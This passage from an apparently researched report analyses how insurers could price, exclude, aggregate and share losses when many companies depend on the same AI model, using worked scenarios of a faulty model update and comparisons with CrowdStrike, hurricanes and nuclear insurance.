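An insurer can ask about permissions in a questionnaire, but Laux and colleagues expect even honest answers to be incomplete and to go out of date quickly. They recommend checking more often from inside the company, with its consent. CyberCube sells risk data to insurers, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the problem is real. A company that fills out a questionnaire in January may connect its agent to the payroll system by March.

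Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with model providers to track customers' use. A provider knows how many requests a customer sends and which model version answers them. It often doesn't know whether a person reviewed the result before any money moved, so the insurer would still need the customer's records.

### CyberCube's six kinds of AI loss

Laux and colleagues sort AI losses into six "event families". The first four columns below follow their scheme, and the last gives one way each kind of loss could reach many companies.

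| Family | Name | What goes wrong | Example | Route to many companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Media, regulatory and protected information | The AI system's design or data breaks the law | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books | A court ruling against a common practice |
| 2 | Output generation failure | A person acts on bad information | Deloitte Australia's report with invented citations | The same false answer to a common question |
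| 3 | Automated decision failure | The AI system makes a harmful decision | An Air Canada chatbot's offer of a refund that didn't exist | A faulty model version |
| 4 | AI physical perils | An AI system causes injury or damage | A $243 million verdict over a fatal Tesla crash | A faulty update to many vehicles or robots |
| 5 | Adversarial exploitation | Attackers use AI systems or trick them | A break-in to more than 600 network security devices | A worm or an automated campaign |
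| 6 | Supply chain and dependency failure | A model, connector or computing centre fails or becomes unavailable | The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 | An outage or withdrawal that affects every user |

Laux and colleagues consider family 6 among the most systemic because one event could affect every user of a model at once. Family 5 includes both isolated and systemic events. Criminals tailored one attack to the engineering firm Arup, where an employee sent them about $25.6 million after a video call with AI-generated copies of colleagues. An AI-enabled worm could spread through many organisations.

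The 600 devices that were broken into were all made by Fortinet and were in at least 55 countries. The attacker used AI tools to find devices with weak passwords, and didn't exploit a flaw in the products. AI made it easy to do this at hundreds of organisations. The case is especially useful to insurers because a list of flawed products would not have identified the victims.

A faulty model version is harder to classify because the cause belongs in family 6, but the losses would appear as bad advice or bad decisions, which belong in families 2 and 3. An insurer that uses the scheme should therefore record the cause of each claim separately from its effect.

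The scheme has no probabilities or loss estimates. Insurers can use it to check that they haven't forgotten a kind of loss, but not yet to calculate how much capital they need.

### The Zurich and St. Gallen interviews

In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI resilience challenge*. Its main warning, according to the university's *AI Resilience* (2026), is that AI systems that seem independent can share underlying weaknesses. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) reports that two companies with no shared provider may still have systems with similar data, design or decision rules, and that these systems may fail in similar ways. *The AI resilience challenge* calls this correlation, as distinct from concentration.

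University researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists between July and September 2026. The joint team then sorted risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. Zone 1 contains limited, understandable losses that existing insurance can in principle cover. Zone 2 contains risks with identifiable causes that can affect many companies, such as a provider's outage. In zone 3, nobody can easily explain the error or say who is liable. Zone 4 contains systemic risks whose causes and size are almost impossible to determine in advance.

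Risks can move between zones. A misread invoice would normally belong in zone 1, but it would move to zone 2 if a large software supplier adopted the layout that causes the mistake.

Interviews can show what experienced insurers worry about and what information they lack, but they can't measure how often separate AI systems fail together. Nearly three-quarters of the people interviewed worked for Zurich, and colleagues tend to hear about the same cases, so their answers are weaker evidence than 50 independent opinions would be. The study also cites the CrowdStrike outage. That outage is a good example of concentration, but it doesn't show that systems from different providers fail together. The experiments on shared model errors are much better evidence for that.

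The study recommends that companies map their AI dependencies beyond their direct suppliers, and test whether they can override AI decisions or switch to an alternative during a disruption. The resulting data could help insurers. For example, if a company finds in a test that switching takes six hours, its insurer can use that number instead of guessing.

### Calls for AI stress tests

In a stress test, insurers or banks calculate how a specified disaster would affect their finances. According to Trout and colleagues, the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee called for stress-test scenarios involving AI in its January 2026 report on AI in financial services. Trout and colleagues support the idea and think the Bank of England and its Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises insurers, should help develop the scenarios. In July 2026, they were still urging both bodies to begin.

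Trout and colleagues want each disaster scenario to define the event, explain how losses would build up across policies, and estimate the 1-in-100-year or 1-in-250-year loss.

Another proposal is to use an American terrorism insurance programme. Every year, the Federal Insurance Office asks insurers in the programme to model a particular attack, and it could choose one that involves AI. This would be fairly easy to arrange, but it would test insurers against a deliberate attack rather than a developer's mistake.

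### A faulty update in 200,000 deployments

An invented scenario shows how much such an estimate depends on its assumptions. Suppose 200,000 deployments run on the same model, and each takes 500 consequential actions a day, such as sending a payment or changing a customer's account. One action in 10 million causes a loss, at an average of $50,000. The deployments take 100 million actions a day in total, so there are about ten incidents a day, which cost $500,000 a day, or about $183 million a year.

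The provider then releases a faulty update that raises the rate to one action in 10,000, and withdraws it after two days. The cost is:

deployments affected × actions per day × faulty error rate × days × cost per incident

| How far the fault reaches | Deployments affected | Incidents in two days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deployments | 200,000 | 20,000 | $1 billion |
| Only the 5% that meet a triggering condition | 10,000 | 1,000 | $50 million |
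| Only the 1% in the first stage of release | 2,000 | 200 | $10 million |
| First stage only, and 5% of that group meet the condition | 100 | 10 | $500,000 |

A triggering condition might be that the agent handles invoices in more than one currency. The 1 percent case assumes customers find their losses quickly enough for the provider to stop the release.

In the worst case, losses over two days exceed those of five ordinary years. But deployments average only 0.1 incidents each over those two days, so about 181,000 of the 200,000 have no loss. If the provider asked a few customers whether the update was working, most would truthfully say yes.

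The $1 billion is the total loss to businesses, before retentions and limits determine how much insurers pay. It is less than a fifth of Parametrix's estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike outage, and that estimate covered only the largest American companies.

### The inputs that matter most

The cost is the product of the inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the cost. The inputs with the widest range of plausible values therefore matter most. The table changes one input at a time from the $1 billion case.

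| Input | Value in the $1 billion case | Alternative | New cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deployments on the model | 100% | 27–56% | $270–560 million | Surveys, mostly of spending |
| Share that meet the triggering condition | 100% | 5% | $50 million | A few partial records |
| Faulty error rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | $10 million | No published measurements |
| Time until withdrawal | 2 days | 78 minutes | $27 million | CrowdStrike's timeline |
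| Time until withdrawal | 2 days | 34 days | $17 billion | AI providers' accounts of past faults |
| Cost per incident | $50,000 | $5,000 | $100 million | No systematic claims history |

The provider's market share has the most data, and published estimates for OpenAI differ only by a factor of about two, from 27 to 56 percent. Estimates of a faulty model's error rate could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, so more precise market surveys would improve the overall estimate very little.

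The evidence on duration is better. The seven quality faults that OpenAI and Anthropic described lasted between 4 and 34 days, so two days is optimistic for a fault that is hard to notice. But those faults were much milder than this one, and people should notice a severe fault sooner. The $17 billion figure would require about 340,000 losses before anyone withdrew the update, which is hard to believe unless the losses stayed hidden. An insurer therefore should not simply combine the worst error rate with the longest duration.

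Two past incidents give some indirect evidence of how far a shared failure could reach. CrowdStrike's file disrupted about a quarter of the Fortune 500, and the misrouting fault of 2025 affected about 30 percent of Claude Code users at least once. Neither figure gives the share of companies whose agents would make a costly mistake. Experiments show that copies of a model usually fail on the same questions, but they don't measure how many customers would ask those questions in the same two days.

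The average cost per incident may also depend on the cause. Suppose that of every 100 ordinary incidents, 99 cost $5,000 and one costs about $4.5 million. The average is still about $50,000. But 20,000 incidents would cost $100 million if the fault affected only the small, routine actions, and $90 billion if it affected only large transfers. An ordinary frequency-severity model can't represent this difference because it treats the number of incidents and their costs as independent.

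The normal error rate of one in 10 million doesn't appear in the formula, so measuring it more precisely wouldn't improve the estimate.

Insurers can sometimes estimate rare losses reasonably well without much claims history. Trout and colleagues, citing an earlier article by Trout, say that nuclear insurers were doing so with "remarkable accuracy" by the 1970s, and credit the insurers' engineers and frequent site inspections. Inspections of AI agents could similarly improve estimates of their permissions, checks and the conditions that trigger failures. But an AI model may change much faster than a nuclear plant, possibly several times between inspections.

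### Why independent counts rule out such days

An actuary who assumed that incidents were independent would probably model the daily count as a Poisson distribution with a mean of ten and a standard deviation of about three. Under this model, a day with 30 or more incidents should happen about once in 11,000 years.

Even in the 1 percent case, there are about 110 incidents a day during the faulty update, including the ordinary ones. Under the Poisson model, the probability of such a day is less than one in 10^72. In the worst case, with 10,000 incidents a day, it is one in a number with more than 25,000 digits. An insurer that relied on this model would hold no capital against a faulty update.

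The calculation correctly gives the chance of 10,000 incidents occurring through bad luck alone while the error rate stays at one in 10 million. In the scenario, however, the rate rises a thousandfold for everyone affected. Allowing for some uncertainty about the rate doesn't solve the problem. If the daily rate varied with a standard deviation of half its average, the standard deviation of the daily count would rise only from about three to about six.

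The actuary therefore has to add the faulty update as a separate event, with its own probability and cost:

| Model | Average annual loss | 1-in-200-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent incidents only | $183 million | $190 million |
| With a 1% annual chance of the $1 billion event | $193 million | About $1.2 billion |

For simplicity, every incident here costs exactly $50,000. The average rises by only about 5 percent, while the 1-in-200-year loss becomes six times as large. The 1 percent is invented. A real figure would need evidence such as how often providers release faulty updates and how many of those get through testing.

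The reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurance firm Armilla also warn, in a report quoted by Asia Insurance Review, that loss histories and the other usual measures become unreliable for systemic AI risk. Both firms have a commercial interest in new methods, but the scenario supports their warning. Loss histories remain useful for pricing the ten ordinary incidents a day.

### When each incident costs more

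The scenario so far uses a fixed cost of $50,000 per incident, regardless of the number of incidents. In a real event, the average cost could rise with the number of incidents, because repair specialists would be in short supply and harm could spread between organisations.

After a hurricane, thousands of homeowners need builders at the same time, so prices rise and damaged houses wait longer for repairs. Property insurers call this demand surge. A faulty AI update could cause a similar shortage of people who can trace an agent's actions, recover payments and restore records.

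Suppose specialists can resolve 100 extra incidents a day, and each day of waiting costs a company $500. With 20,000 incidents, the last company waits 200 days and the average company waits 100. The average cost per incident rises by $50,000, which doubles the total to $2 billion. With N incidents, k resolved per day and a waiting cost of w per day, the extra cost is approximately:

w × N² / (2k)

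The number of incidents is squared because each additional incident also lengthens the queue. With 1,000 incidents, the average wait is only five days, which adds $2.5 million to the $50 million cost.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers approve specialist response firms in advance. This should save time after an ordinary incident, but it adds little capacity in a shared failure if every insurer has approved the same few firms.

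A shared cause could also make some repairs cheaper. Engineers would need to diagnose the fault only once, and companies could use another provider's model to search their records for suspicious actions. The savings would be largest when the same correction works everywhere, as when technicians deleted CrowdStrike's faulty file. They would be smaller for a payment to the wrong supplier, because someone has to persuade the recipient to return the money.

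Harm can also spread from one organisation to another. For example, a retailer's agent might order 10,000 units instead of 100, and the wholesaler's agent might then buy extra stock and book lorries. If each incident causes an average of m further incidents elsewhere, and each of those causes m more, the total is the original number multiplied by:

1 / (1 − m)

With m at 0.1, spreading adds about 11 percent to the number of incidents. At 0.5 it doubles the number, and at 0.9 it multiplies it by ten. If m reaches 1, the harm keeps spreading until somebody intervenes or no more organisations are exposed.

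Normally, m is probably low because the wholesaler's agent would question such a strange order. But if both agents run on the same faulty model, the wholesaler's agent may accept it. A shared fault can therefore cause more mistakes and weaken the checks that usually contain them.

There is little evidence about the size of m. Researchers have demonstrated malicious instructions that copy themselves from one agent to another, but Trout and colleagues knew of no major loss from them. Cueto mentions research by the Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics that found Fortune 100 companies report 24 percent more causal links between their risks than in 2019. The companies may have become more connected, or they may now describe their risks more thoroughly.

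The two effects reinforce each other, because harm that spreads also lengthens the queue for repairs. If m is 0.5, the 20,000 original incidents become 40,000. The average wait doubles to 200 days, and a wait of that length adds $100,000 to the cost of each incident. The total is then 40,000 incidents at $150,000 each, or $6 billion. Either effect alone would have doubled the original $1 billion, but together they multiply it by six.

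A narrow triggering condition reduces both effects. If only 5 percent of deployments are affected, most of the organisations they deal with still have working checks, so little harm should spread. If none spreads, the total cost is about $53 million, including the cost of waiting. The fault that reaches every deployment affects 20 times as many deployments but costs more than 100 times as much.

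## How insurers limit, exclude and share the risk

A faulty update to a popular AI model might cost businesses $50 million or several billion dollars, and nobody can yet say which is more realistic. Insurers still have to decide how much of such a loss to cover. Their contracts are useful evidence of how much they think they can bear, because an insurer that misjudges a contract loses money. But an insurer may exclude a risk because it expects large losses, because it can't estimate them, or because it hopes to sell separate cover.

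### Cover that nobody priced

Most insurance for AI agents is silent cover, meaning that the policy neither mentions AI losses nor excludes them. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. Suppose an accountant's agent makes a mistake in a client's tax return. The accountant's professional liability policy would probably pay, because it covers professional errors whatever software the accountant used. But the insurer has charged nothing for the risk that the same model makes the same mistake for a thousand accountants.

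Insurers can't easily see how large this exposure is. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a survey in which the Lloyd's Market Association found that insurers collect little information about AI when they sell policies. Rosanes (2026) reports in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* that, for this reason, confirmed AI claims understate the exposure.

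Underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts, may also be too relaxed. Trout and colleagues note that nearly half of those in a Lloyd's survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a separate survey reported mature controls over autonomous agents. (Underwriters may have picked better customers than average, which could explain part of the gap.)

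Old policy wording is risky for customers too. The drug company Merck spent years in court over about $1.4 billion in losses from the 2017 NotPetya malware because its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. Merck and the insurers settled in January 2024.

To deal with silent cyber cover, Lloyd's ordered its insurers to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses, and phased in the rule from January 2020. Trout and colleagues want a similar deadline for AI, and so does CSIS. CSIS accepts that this would produce some new exclusions, but expects customers who can see a gap in their cover to ask someone to fill it.

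### The exclusions of 2026

American insurers often use standard wording from Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO). Since January 2026, an optional ISO form has let them exclude injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI, according to *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026). The form defines generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses, so the definition includes agents as well as chatbots.

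The insurer W. R. Berkley has proposed much broader wording that would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a claimant's lawyer could then end the defendant's cover by mentioning AI in the complaint.

More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of the requests, according to CSIS. A filing allows an insurer to exclude AI but doesn't require it to, and AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers were still silent on AI in September 2026 and that the market had no clear standard. The number of filings therefore probably overstates how many customers have lost cover so far.

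Some insurers have clarified their cyber policies instead. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and Coalition has included it in its basic cyber policy since 2025. AXA XL added AI cover in 2024, but only for companies that develop or run their own generative models. That leaves out companies that use a service such as ChatGPT, which are the most exposed to a shared fault.

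Two counts of AI cover and exclusions differ widely. Leung and colleagues found 461 combinations of an AI threat and an insurance product on which insurers had taken a visible position. About 53 percent were explicit cover, 28 percent were silent and 20 percent were exclusions. They call the 53 percent an upper bound because they included 14 products designed to cover AI and took insurers' marketing at face value. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, examined 112 combinations of AI risks and ordinary business policies and classed 90 as excluded. That count probably includes many losses that the policy would not cover even if AI were not involved.

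The ISO exclusion form does less to limit accumulation risk than the attention it has received suggests. It changes general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage. If agents paid the wrong suppliers or stopped taking bookings, most companies would claim on their cyber, crime or professional policies. An insurer could therefore add the exclusion to every general liability policy it sells and still have a large exposure to one faulty model. In July 2026, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions specifically for AI agents.

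### Excluding the model provider's mistakes

Some insurers already exclude large outages at foundation model providers. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers also exclude hallucinations and systemic defects that originate in the provider's model. This would remove much of the accumulation risk, but also much of the coverage customers want to buy. Leung and colleagues found eight products whose sellers claim to cover hallucinations.

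An exclusion for outages is fairly easy to apply, because the provider and its customers can usually agree on when the service failed. An exclusion for bad decisions is much harder to apply. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the insurer has to show that the fault lay with the model rather than the company's instructions or data. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same request on the model without the company's software, and checking whether the agent had retrieved false information or received instructions that encouraged the mistake. They consider this exclusion effectively unenforceable without detailed logs.

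They also expect few claims to be large enough to justify such an investigation. This is a serious weakness in a shared failure, where a thousand claims could each be too small to investigate but add up to a huge loss. The insurer could examine a sample, but by then the provider may have withdrawn the faulty version, in which case nobody could repeat the test.

An insurer could instead exclude a model's mistakes only when they affect many companies at once. A customer with one wrong payment would then not know whether it had cover until somebody found out how many other companies the same mistake had affected.

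### Low limits

The largest limits on policies written specifically for AI are $25 million at Armilla and $50 million at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Trout and colleagues think the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much. In ordinary policies, insurers can add a sub-limit, a lower cap for one kind of loss. For example, a $10 million cyber policy might pay only $1 million for losses caused by AI.

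Low limits suggest that insurers are wary of very large single claims, but such limits give little protection against many moderate claims at once. An insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a $25 million limit, has promised up to $25 billion. If a faulty model update cost each customer $2 million, the insurer would lose $2 billion before retentions. The insurer also has to restrict how many of its customers depend on the same model, which it can't do without finding out which models they use.

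Munich Re has sold a different kind of cover, aiSure, since 2018. The seller of an AI system guarantees its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. Leung and colleagues note that Munich Re charges by volume, limits each guarantee and receives regular performance reports. Munich Re could use the reports to spot a cluster of failures early, which would be especially useful for a fault that lasts for weeks.

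### One event or a thousand?

Many policies apply the retention and limit to each event, and an aggregation clause determines which losses count as the same event. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the policy wording made the destruction of the Twin Towers one event or two.

Suppose a software company sells an invoicing agent to 1,000 businesses. A faulty model version causes losses at all of them, and they all claim against the software company. Its liability policy has a retention of $100,000 per event and pays up to $10 million per event above that.

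| Loss per business | Total loss | Insurer pays if this is one event | Insurer pays if these are 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50 million | $10 million | $0 |
| $110,000 | $110 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $300,000 | $300 million | $10 million | $200 million |

When each loss is small, the software company wants a single event, because separate claims would all fall below the retention. When each loss is large, it wants a thousand events, because a single event would reach the limit almost immediately. (Many liability policies also have an annual limit, which would reduce the $200 million.)

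Whether losses count as one event or many also matters when an insurer claims on its own reinsurance. Suppose a faulty model harms 1,000 companies, each with its own policy, and the insurer pays each of them $80,000, or $80 million in total. Its reinsurance covers losses above $20 million per event. The insurer recovers $60 million if the losses count as one event and nothing if they count as 1,000. An insurer might therefore argue for separate events in a dispute with a customer and for a single event in a dispute with its reinsurer.

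Trout and colleagues note that the traditional tests, such as whether losses were close together in time and place, work badly for digital failures. Reinsurance for storms often counts all losses within a fixed period, such as 72 hours, as one event. Under a 72-hour rule, the longest of the Claude Code faults, which lasted 34 days, would have counted as about a dozen events.

Grouping claims by model version is simpler but can also give odd results. In the summer of 2025, three faults in Claude's answers overlapped, and none came from the model itself. Grouping claims by technical cause would separate such faults, but only if the provider published the causes. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers specify in advance which losses to group together. For example, a policy could state whether similar hallucinations caused by one bad set of training data count as a single loss.

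### Is dependence on one model insurable?

Aon and Gallagher Re, two of the largest insurance and reinsurance brokers, both warn about shared AI failures. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers can't afford a provider's mistake "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". In November 2026, Aon repeated its concern about failures at major technology providers (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*).

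According to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, Gallagher Re argues that a flaw in a popular model could cause losses across industries and countries at once, and that contracts with AI vendors leave customers to bear much of the cost. It recommends new insurance products. Gallagher Re and Aon both earn money by arranging cover, so they benefit if clients take these warnings seriously. Three Aon employees are among Trout's co-authors, and Gallagher Re helped launch an AI policy from the insurance firm Testudo.

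Leung and colleagues make the argument more formally, with their six tests of insurability. They think dependence on a few foundation models passes two, because failures are random and customers can't cause them deliberately. It partly passes a third, because providers publish incident reports that help insurers estimate the probability of a failure. But they conclude that it fails the tests of independence, bounded loss and affordable premium.

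Leung and colleagues say that losses wouldn't be independent, because every company using a failed model faces a claim at the same time. This is roughly right for a total outage that lasts longer than everyone's waiting period, but too strong for other faults. The misrouting fault of 2025, for example, never reached most Claude Code users. Hurricane losses aren't independent either, and insurers cover them by holding more capital. Leung and colleagues reply that a model failure, unlike a hurricane, has no external trigger or measurable strength. These differences make AI losses harder to model but don't make them uninsurable.

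Their claim that the maximum loss is unbounded is weaker. They base it on the growing number of companies using AI, but an insurer can't lose more than the sum of its policy limits, which is $25 billion in the example above. That sum may still exceed the insurer's capital. Silent cover makes this problem worse, since one fault could lead the same customer to claim on several policies that the insurer never thought of as AI insurance.

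Insurers charge the expected loss plus the cost of holding enough capital for a bad year. Leung and colleagues instead consider a premium that prices in the largest possible shared loss, which they argue no customer would pay. The earlier example of 10,000 deployments shows how much this difference matters. Suppose investors want a return of 10 percent a year on the capital, and the insurer holds enough for the 1-in-200-year loss in cases A and B and for the $10 billion event in case C.

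| Case | Capital above the expected loss | Annual cost of that capital | Premium per deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: independent failures | $27 million | $2.7 million | $10,300 |
| B: a fault can hit a tenth of deployments | $980 million | $98 million | $19,800 |
| C: a fault can hit every deployment | $9.9 billion | $990 million | $109,000 |

The expected loss is $10,000 per deployment in every case. A shared fault that reaches a tenth of customers roughly doubles the premium, and some customers would pay that. A fault that reaches every customer raises the premium more than tenfold, and in that case Leung and colleagues are probably right. An insurer with many other kinds of business would need less extra capital, because the same capital can also back its other policies.

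In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for explicit AI cover, though their answers did not commit them to buying it. Brokers seem less optimistic. Snape (2026) reports in *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* that the head of the broker CRC Specialty thinks businesses recognise the risk but expects difficult conversations about their insurance budgets.

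In July 2026, Trout and colleagues judged accumulation risk to be "currently low or manageable through exclusions", because most deployments have a narrow scope and the market is young. A low current risk fits the record so far, which includes no known large insured loss from a shared AI fault. But exclusions help only in policies that contain them, and by their own figure, more than 90 percent of the exposure is in policies that don't. Exclusions also protect only the insurer, since the customer still bears the loss. Trout and colleagues expect the risk to grow quickly as companies give agents more important work, so they disagree with Leung and colleagues mainly about the current risk.

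Past technology losses partly support the optimists. Insurers paid only a small part of the CrowdStrike loss, and after ransomware attacks surged in 2020 and 2021, cyber insurers raised prices and kept selling coverage. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom CSIS quotes, argue that worries about AI will also prove exaggerated. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and expect a separate AI insurance market to develop, as one did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature.

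CSIS also argues that cyber losses are easier to contain, because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. This is true of many breaches, but the CrowdStrike outage, which CSIS cites elsewhere in the paper, is a counterexample.

Leung and colleagues say their thesis would be wrong if a provider's failure caused widespread losses without seriously disrupting the insurance market. The CrowdStrike outage was a fairly close test, although CrowdStrike does not supply foundation models and the insured loss was no larger than in an ordinary bad year. Insurers have coped less well with larger unexpected losses. After the September 2001 attacks, many stopped covering terrorism, and the lack of cover grounded airlines and halted construction projects until governments stepped in. The market's ability to absorb moderate losses is therefore only weak evidence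 that it would survive extreme ones.

### Who else could pay

Leung and colleagues compare several ways to share the loss more widely. They expect those in the table to develop roughly in the order listed.

| Remedy | Who pays | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Provider indemnity | The AI company | Some legal claims against its customers |
| Mutual pool | The member companies | Routine losses that insurers won't cover cheaply |
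| Reinsurance | Reinsurers | An event too large for one insurer |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | A rare event that needs more capital than reinsurers offer |
| Government backstop | Taxpayers, after private funds run out | Losses beyond private capital |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to cover (indemnify) business customers for losses from intellectual property claims, but not from most other harm. OpenAI's standard terms otherwise cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that spends $200,000 a year on the model and loses $5 million through the model's errors could recover at most 4 percent of that loss from OpenAI.

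If model providers promised to cover more of their customers' losses, the accumulation risk would move to the providers. OpenAI has reportedly bought up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks. If 1,000 customers each claimed $1 million, the claims would total $1 billion, more than three times that cover.

Customers can also divide their work among several providers, but *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) repeats the warning from Zurich and St. Gallen that losses can still spread between providers.

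In a mutual pool, companies insure one another. Leung and colleagues think this would work best in an industry whose members use AI in similar ways. Similar use makes the risk easier to price but makes accumulation worse. If 200 law firms in a pool rely on the same model, one fault could harm them all, and they would have to top up the pool just after losing money themselves.

Trout and colleagues propose a mutual insurer for AI developers, modelled partly on the one that insures American nuclear plants. Its members could inspect one another and fund safety research, which would address the source of the risk. But there are few such developers, and Trout and colleagues don't expect ordinary insurers and reinsurers to supply most of the money.

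Reinsurance normally works by combining losses that don't coincide. CSIS argues that this fails for AI because customers of different insurers use the same few models, so the pool behaves like one large customer. This is a good objection to a reinsurer that covers only AI. But most reinsurers also cover hurricanes and earthquakes, and there is no particular reason for a faulty model update to coincide with either. They could commit a small part of their capital to AI and still be well diversified, provided they know how much their client insurers have promised in total to pay for AI losses. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to require each insurer to report its amount as a condition of cover.

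With a catastrophe bond, investors hand over money at the start and receive interest. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer keeps some or all of the money. Otherwise the investors get it back. The cover is reliable but expensive, because $100 million of protection requires $100 million in advance, even if the chance of a payout is only 1 percent a year. Cyber catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover.

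No such bond exists yet for AI failures, which Leung and colleagues attribute to the lack of an agreed trigger. A bond that pays when a provider is offline for more than 12 hours would pay for a long outage on a public holiday that cost businesses little, but not for an update that sent money to the wrong suppliers for a month. A bond could instead pay when total claims from one incident exceed a threshold, but investors and insurers would then have to agree on which claims belong to the same incident.

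CSIS proposes that the US government prepare to cover the most extreme losses. The proposal is based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which divides liability for a nuclear accident into layers. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest.

For AI, CSIS mentions a first layer of roughly $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and credits the outline to Trout and colleagues. Their $500 million figure is for nuclear power, and they call the proportions in their own AI scheme illustrative, so these numbers don't estimate what AI would need. CSIS considers the numbers less important than the principle that private money should pay first, so that companies still have a reason to prevent accidents.

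Under this plan, Congress would design the scheme now but wait for better loss data before putting it into effect. It would specify which model failures qualify, how large the losses must be, and which official decides. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed AI auditors, sponsored the research. The paper also recommends licensing them, but Fathom has no obvious stake in the backstop.

CSIS acknowledges that the comparison with nuclear power is imperfect. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites, whereas companies have built foundation models into millions of business processes. It is also unclear who would fund the industry's layer. If the main model providers did, two of them might have to pay for a mistake by the third. That would give them a reason to watch one another's safety, but they would probably resist the arrangement. Price-Anderson covers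 liability for harm to others, so a close copy would not compensate companies for their own lost income in an outage.

A government guarantee can also make companies careless. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the American terrorism insurance programme has had this effect. They describe that programme as a subsidy, whereas Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest amount of money.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes of up to about $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones. The faulty update in 200,000 deployments cost $1 billion in its basic form and $6 billion with repair delays and spreading harm. Losses of that size would probably be too small to reach a government backstop. Businesses, insurers and reinsurers would have to divide them under their existing contracts, most of which don't mention AI.
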